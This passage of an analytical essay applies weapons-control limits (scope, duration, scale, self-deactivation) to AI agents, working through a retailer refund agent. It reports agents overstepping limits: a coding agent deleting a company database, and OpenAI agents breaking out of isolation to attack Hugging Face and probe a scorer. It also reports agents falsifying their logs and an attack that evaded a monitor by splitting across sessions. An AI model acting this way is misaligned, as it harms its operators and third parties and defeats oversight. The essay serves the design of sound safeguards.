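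The agent's area was officially the staging environment, but in practice it included everything the token could open. Abdelwahab explains that Railway offered narrower tokens but did not make it obvious which one to choose. The retailer could make the same mistake with its customer database and payroll. They may look like separate systems, but if one login opens both, payroll is inside the refund agent's area.

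Restrictions can also get lost between the person who sets them and the system that enforces them. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that correctly allows an agent to send one summary to one person, but the credential behind it permits sending any mail, so the mail service can check the credential properly and still let the agent write to anyone. Similarly, "refund only the card that paid" could become "may issue refunds". The area can grow even after the manager has checked it, if a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same.

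Giving an agent access to a second system also creates risks from using the two together. Muruaga points out that an agent with permission to read confidential documents and to send email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. The number of pairs to check rises from one with two systems to 45 with ten. In one set of tests, Muruaga's scheme blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks when its list of forbidden combinations was complete, but 39.9% succeeded when the list lacked a single pair.

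### Checks before the agent starts

The PocketOS case suggests starting with the credentials. The manager, or more likely an engineer, needs to find every login and token on the machines the agent will use, including those nobody meant it to have.

They should also sort the agent's actions by how far the retailer can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, 2026) uses four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. An idempotent action has the same effect however often the agent repeats it. Setting a loyalty balance to 300 points is idempotent, while adding 300 points is not. Merging two records is reversible if the retailer keeps copies of the originals. A refund is compensable, since the retailer can ask for the money back but may annoy the customer. Sending an email is irreversible.

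The manager should then ask whether another plan would need less access. The agent could compare the records on the retailer's own computers or send them to an outside matching service. Zhou and Zhang argue that if the first plan would work as well and disclose less, trimming the second plan's permissions misses the point. They also suggest authorising exploration separately. The agent would first get read-only access and produce a list of proposed merges, and the manager would remove the father and son from the list before anything changed. When the agent carries out a merge on the approved list, it resembles a drone sent to a target a person has picked.

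People seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Part of the gap may exist because plans are more often a matter of taste. A list of 9,600 merges would probably be read no more carefully than 9,600 separate requests, so the manager should ask for about 100 at a time.

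### Stopping halfway through a customer

The refund agent can do harm by stopping when its time runs out, whereas a weapon that does so usually just misses its target. If the agent stops after copying a customer's orders but before deleting the newer record, the extra payment appears in both records, and a later run may refund it twice. If it stops after deleting the record but before issuing the refund, the customer gets nothing, and the database contains no sign that anything is unfinished.

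The limit should therefore control when the agent may start on a customer. Before starting, the agent reserves all five actions that customer needs, so a cap of 500 actions covers 100 customers. At one action every six seconds, a customer takes 30 seconds, so no copy of the agent should start on a new one in the last 30 seconds of the hour. The login should expire a little later, as a back-up. But if someone presses stop because the agent is merging different people's records, it should stop at once, even partway through a customer. Staff can repair the few unfinished cases from a log.

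The agent's work for some customers will still go wrong partway through, for example because the payment system fails. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles this by grouping related actions into a transaction. Reversible actions take effect immediately, but emails and other irreversible ones wait until the rest have succeeded. If something fails, the software undoes the completed actions in reverse order and discards the unsent email. *Cordon* (2026) likewise delays irreversible effects until software can check the task as a whole.

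Mohammadi and colleagues tested their system on retail customer-service tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call. It completed 57% of the tasks cleanly, while six of the seven alternatives completed between 0% and 7%. The seventh, which replays work from saved checkpoints, did about as well at 53%. The test used only 30 tasks per method and involved faults rather than expired limits, but either can leave a task half done. In a separate test, the system held back all 500 emails it should not have sent and released all 500 valid ones.

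Undoing a merge does not reverse actions that others have already taken using the merged data. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out, other agents may already have used the data that a failed agent produced. A marketing agent might have sent the son an offer based on his father's purchases.

A refund request that gets no reply is especially hard to handle. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. Until the payment company confirms what happened, the retailer should count the $20 as spent. If the agent tries again, it should reuse the same reference number so that the payment company can recognise the repeat. But an agent that gets no reply may try something else. If it issues two $10 store credits instead, neither will match the original request, and the customer may end up with $40.

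### Renewing an authorisation without looking

The whole job takes 48,000 actions, or 96 authorisations of 500 each. If the manager clicks "continue" every time without checking the agent's work, the expected number of harmful actions is 48, the same as with no cap. The cap limits how much harm can occur between reviews, so it achieves nothing if there are no reviews. The same applies to a drone whose operator keeps renewing a 20-minute limit without any new information.

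People often approve requests without looking. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. It also gave 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous request each, partway through a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users, and Anthropic used the results to promote an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the manager in this example would reach 50 renewals about halfway through the job.

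Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Many products offer an "always allow" option, which, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), silently widens what the user trusts.

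Starting a new session can have the same effect as a careless renewal. Muruaga's scheme blocked 23 of 24 attack variants designed by someone who knew exactly how it worked. The other variant succeeded by splitting the attack across two sessions, because the scheme's record of earlier actions resets with each session. The retailer should apply its cap to the whole job, so that restarting the agent does not restore the allowance.

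For a renewal to be useful, the manager needs different information than for an ordinary permission request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that an action may not itself contain the information a person needs to judge it. "Refund $20 to this card" looks harmless unless the manager can see that another copy of the agent refunded the same card a minute ago. Before renewing, the manager should see the money spent, the requests with no confirmed outcome, any complaints, and a random sample of finished merges.

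Checking 20 of the last 100 merges gives about a 90% chance of finding a mistake if ten of the 100 are wrong, but only a 20% chance if one is. So the review would probably catch a bad matching rule, which would cause repeated errors, but would miss most isolated errors. At a minute per merge, 96 such reviews would take 32 hours, four times as long as the ten copies need for the whole job. The manager could reasonably start with batches of 100 customers, allow larger ones as reviews keep finding no mistakes, and return to small batches whenever the matching rule, the software or the source of the records changes.

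## Objections to treating weapons limits as a model for AI agents

The retailer could find a civilian version of nearly every weapons limit, but that doesn't mean the limits suit AI agents. The ICRC worked them out for machines that kill people in wars. An agent that issues refunds can do different kinds of damage, and it may respond differently when a limit gets in its way. Some of these differences matter less than they seem to at first.

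### People can repair most agent errors

The ICRC bases its argument on a legal duty to judge every attack, and a mistaken attack can kill people. But no law requires the user of a shopping agent to judge each of its actions in advance, and a shop can correct a wrong refund. Only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled seemed irreversible.

Autonomous machines are also harder to run in war. The ICRC points out that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict, because hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other systems are more of a problem there than in peacetime. But outsiders try to trick AI agents in peacetime too. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) warn in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* that people can manipulate agents into disclosing too much.

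But the argument from foresight also applies outside the law of war, as the refund agent example shows. It is a reason for limits whenever some possible results would be serious, even if they are less extreme than killing.

Some agents already work where mistakes could be serious. In the riskiest groups of actions that Anthropic found, agents moved containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories and retrieved patients' medical records. Anthropic could not rule out that these actions were simulated, but warned that a single error could still have significant consequences.

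Irreversible actions could also cause most of the losses, even though they make up a small share of the total. Suppose one action in 1,000 goes wrong, and a reversible mistake costs $20 to fix while an irreversible one causes an average loss of $5,000. In a million actions, 992 reversible mistakes would cost about $20,000 and eight irreversible ones would cost $40,000, so fewer than 1% of the mistakes would cause about two-thirds of the losses.

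Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control at one level without losing it at a higher one, which suggests a way to separate the serious cases. A shop that refunds the wrong customer still controls its finances. PocketOS lost control of its service when a coding agent deleted its live database, but it got its data back. Without that data, the company might have lost its business.

So the objection narrows the comparison to agents that can do serious harm, and it rules out any claim that the law of war requires limits on civilian software. Whether an agent can do serious harm depends on what it can access as well as on its task. An agent that compares television prices hardly needs a time limit, but it might need one if it can also access its user's savings.

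### What an agent leaves behind

An agent can have effects after its run ends, just as a mine can kill people years after a battle. A one-hour limit on the run would not stop the agent from scheduling a job for next week, saving instructions for a later session or sending a message that somebody acts on later.

*Richard* (2026) describes a voice assistant for phones whose background tasks continue after the user ends a voice session. Cancelling a task does not undo what it has already written to outside services.

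*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) sorts one agent's tools by how long their effects last. Even without a network connection, the agent could influence its next session through stored files, the scheduler and messages it had already sent. Blocking six lasting channels would stop anything passing from one session to the next, even with the network on. The count of six comes from one agent in one session, so other agents may have more or fewer channels. But anyone who inspects an idle agent could see no activity and miss everything it has scheduled.

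A time limit on each session may not limit the whole job either. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent meant to work by itself for tens of hours. The researchers reset it every hour, and five minutes before each reset their software prompted it to update its notes, which the next session could read. Every session would have satisfied a one-hour limit. Like the retailer's cap on actions, a time limit therefore has to apply to the whole job, including any later session that uses the notes.

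Some designers have begun to list what a civilian equivalent of self-deactivation would have to cover. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, want the software that ends an agent to cancel the agent's pending requests, revoke access the agent has received or passed on, close its sessions and write a final record. If the software cannot cancel a request, it should record how to compensate for the effects. Kochar and colleagues, starting from privacy, propose something similar in their list of user preferences. Its "persistence" category covers removing an agent's access, integrations, scheduled jobs and entry points when the task ends.

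Together with the problem of saved notes, these proposals suggest roughly the following.

| What the agent leaves | What deactivation would do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | Delete them | Whatever they have already done |
| Logins, including those it gave to other agents | Revoke them | Requests that a service has already accepted |
| Notes for later sessions | Delete them, or have a person check them | Copies stored elsewhere |
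| Messages | Cancel the unsent ones | Messages that people have received |
| Data held by other companies | Ask for deletion | Anything they have used or passed on |

The last row is the hardest. Kochar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a trip. The user's name and travel dates reach a travel agent, a hotel agent and a booking system, but the user typically knows only about the agent they spoke to. Shutting down that agent does not delete the user's data from the other three.

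The clean-up may also fail, which is why the 1996 protocol required mines to have a back-up. The nearest equivalent would be to make everything an agent creates expire by default. For example, a scheduled job that can run only on the agent's temporary login stops working when the login expires, even if nobody deletes the job. Engineers would have to test this in live systems, because self-destructing mines seem to have performed much worse in Kuwait than on the proving ground.

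Deactivation is harder for agents in one respect, because an agent's lasting effects are often the purpose of the job, while a mine's are unwanted. A user who asks an agent to book a flight and set up a weekly backup wants both to remain after the run ends. Setting an expiry date is therefore not enough, and someone also has to decide at the start what should remain. The ICRC similarly holds that a self-deactivation mechanism in a weapon does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions.

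The objection does not invalidate the comparison. A limit on running time is not enough for agents, just as the rules on mines would not have been enough if they had covered only the battle. The mine rules are a good place to look for what else rules for agents should cover.

### An agent can reason about its limits

An AI agent that makes its own plans may treat a limit as an obstacle to its goal, whereas a munition has no plan that a time limit could obstruct. Davidovic contrasts agents that use large language models with older military software, whose programmers had to specify in advance what it should look for. An agent told to keep control of the air over a sector could set its own sub-goals, such as identifying threats and coordinating interceptors, and reorder them when something new appeared on radar.

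In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the main aim was apparently to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned task but joined in anyway.

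The incident is mostly relevant to limits on where agents may operate, because OpenAI had intended a boundary around each agent and the boundaries failed. It is also relevant to limits on scale, because a cap on each agent would not have limited what 700 of them did together.

The evidence on duration is a little more encouraging. Activity against Hugging Face fell significantly once many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, although METR also attributes the fall to the lack of useful results. Still, a company can end a run without the agent's cooperation. But shorter runs might not have prevented the attack, because agents that started later could read what earlier ones had written.

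The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all major AI companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its user's boundaries and by what it did to avoid detection.

One reply is that limits enforced outside the agent, such as the payment system's $20 cap on refunds, do not depend on the agent obeying them. But OpenAI had also relied on barriers outside the agents, and a capable agent can search for a weakness the engineers overlooked.

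The statistics that engineers use for mines also don't hold for agents that share what they find. The 1996 protocol allows one mine in a thousand to still work after 120 days, so out of 1,200 mines, about one might still work. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past its limit. About one gets past if the agents cannot communicate, but if they can, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a way and all 1,200 can then use it.

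The weapons rules are still useful for deciding what to limit, but they are not evidence that a limit on an AI agent will hold. Tests on mines cannot show how well a limit works against a system that looks for ways around it. Before anyone relies on such a limit, engineers would have to test it by having agents try to break it.

### Short limits and long tasks

METR reported in June 2026 that current agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Much of an agent's value lies in such tasks, and a rule that stopped it every hour could destroy that value. Armies face a similar problem when jamming makes it hard for drones to keep checking in with an operator. Competing companies will probably also want to loosen limits that slow them down.

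Some evidence suggests that greater autonomy for AI agents coincides with better results. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code doubled its success rate on the hardest tasks between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This does not show that intervening less improved the results, because the agent may have become more capable, giving people less reason to intervene.

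It is easy to overestimate how much a time limit would restrict an AI agent, because a task that takes a person weeks may not take an agent weeks. In an earlier estimate, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's success rate at about 50% on tasks that take people nearly five hours. Anthropic notes that the five hours measured how hard the tasks were, not how long the model ran.

Unlike a drone under jamming, a civilian agent can also usually reach its user, so it only has to wait for a person's attention. Suppose a job needs 40 hours of computing and starts at nine on a Monday. Its manager works nine to five on weekdays, takes 15 minutes to answer each request during the day, and renews the authorisation at nine if the agent stopped overnight.

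| Time limit | Authorisations | Job finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Wednesday, 1 a.m. |
| Seven hours | 6 | Wednesday, 9.15 p.m. |
| One hour | 40 | The following Monday, 3 p.m. |

The seven-hour limit delays the job by less than a day. The one-hour limit delays it by more than five days and requires 40 approvals, which the manager would probably start granting without reviewing them. A moderate limit might therefore provide better oversight than a strict one, with less delay.

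Interruptions sometimes help an agent keep working. *Is this machine playing?* introduced hourly resets because after a few hours its agent became less active and often got stuck in idle loops. The paper predicts that resets will become unnecessary as agents improve. The software restarted the agent automatically, so the pauses involved no human decision.

If an agent needs to run for days, its owner can tighten the other limits instead, as Boulanin and colleagues proposed for weapons. A coding agent could work all week on a copy of a program if it had no way to publish the result.

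The objection therefore does not invalidate the comparison. It would be a strong argument against a universal one-hour rule, but the ICRC has never proposed a universal figure even for weapons.

### Harm within the limit

A duration limit helps only if serious harm takes time, and for software it often doesn't. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the PocketOS agent deleted the database and its backups with a single call to the hosting company. A one-minute limit would not have prevented this. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reported that the founder, Jeremy Crane, argued such failures were inevitable while AI firms connected agents to live systems without checking that the connections were safe.

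Weapons have the same weakness, since a drone with a 20-minute limit can hit a house in its third minute.

A limit on scale does better against a fast burst of actions. AI Engineer (2026), a conference for people who build software with AI, published a talk on one version, an allowance that refills. Each user or program may take a limited number of disruptive actions in a given period without asking anyone. Beyond that, the system rejects further requests until enough time has passed. If the allowance refills steadily, the worst case is:

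most actions before someone reacts = full allowance + refill rate × reaction time

A refilling allowance limits how fast an agent can do damage but not the total, so an agent that works overnight also needs a fixed cap. Suppose an agent may delete ten records at once and regains ten deletions an hour. If it goes wrong and staff notice within half an hour, it can delete at most 15 records. If it goes wrong as staff leave in the evening and they return 14 hours later, it can delete up to 150.

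Neither kind of cap helps when a single action can do the damage. A limit of one deletion would still have let the PocketOS agent delete the database. The owner can keep such actions out of the agent's area or require a person's approval for them. The same talk suggests reserving approval for actions whose failures might go unnoticed. In its example, an agent may switch a software test back on without asking, because any problem will be obvious, but needs a person's consent to switch a test off, because nobody may notice what the test would have caught.

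Another remedy is to delay the harm, as Railway did by holding such deletions for 48 hours. This gives people time to react without slowing the rest of the agent's work. Armies can rarely delay a missile launch for two days after deciding to fire.

The objection rules out relying on duration limits alone, but it does not refute the wider comparison, because the ICRC asks for several kinds of limit together.

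### Who can check the limit

An inspector can hardly verify a time limit that exists only in a rival army's software. A company that hosts an AI agent can monitor it much more easily, because the agent's requests pass through the company's computers. The company can record those requests and stop the agent. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* describes further proposals, including automatic monitoring and identity codes that would let users and auditors see which agent they are dealing with.

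Such checks can be extensive. METR reports that in the Hugging Face investigation, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. An army would be unlikely to give outsiders that much access after a suspicious strike.

OpenAI invited the researchers to investigate, chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record on a small scale, so a log is good evidence only if the agent cannot alter it.

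According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. A rule could require this of companies much more easily than a treaty could require it of armies.

Even a host does not see everything needed to check an agent's limits. In February 2026 Anthropic could not reliably link the separate requests of a business customer's agent, so it could not have checked whether that agent had stayed within a limit of one hour or 500 actions. It also could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed the agent's work. The customer can see the whole session and the bank can see the trades, so each has to check part of the limit.

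Kochar and colleagues point out that when agents delegate tasks, an agent further down the chain may not know which user it is working for, which makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable. They also checked the documented user controls of 30 AI products, but caution that documentation does not show whether the controls work as described.

The main exception is a model that people download and run themselves. Its owner can delete the logs or remove the time limit, much as an army can change a number in a drone's settings, and no host can stop them. Outside services still provide some protection. A bank can refuse a payment above a cap whichever model requests it, and an email provider can block an account that sends too many messages. These services cannot do much about an agent that stays on its owner's computers or breaks into other systems.

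The objection therefore defeats the comparison for hosted agents, but the difference between them and weapons favours limits. Weapons are hard to inspect, which seriously weakens any treaty on them, and rules for hosted agents need not have the same weakness. The comparison largely holds for models that people run themselves, and the most dependable limits on those are probably the ones that banks and other services enforce.
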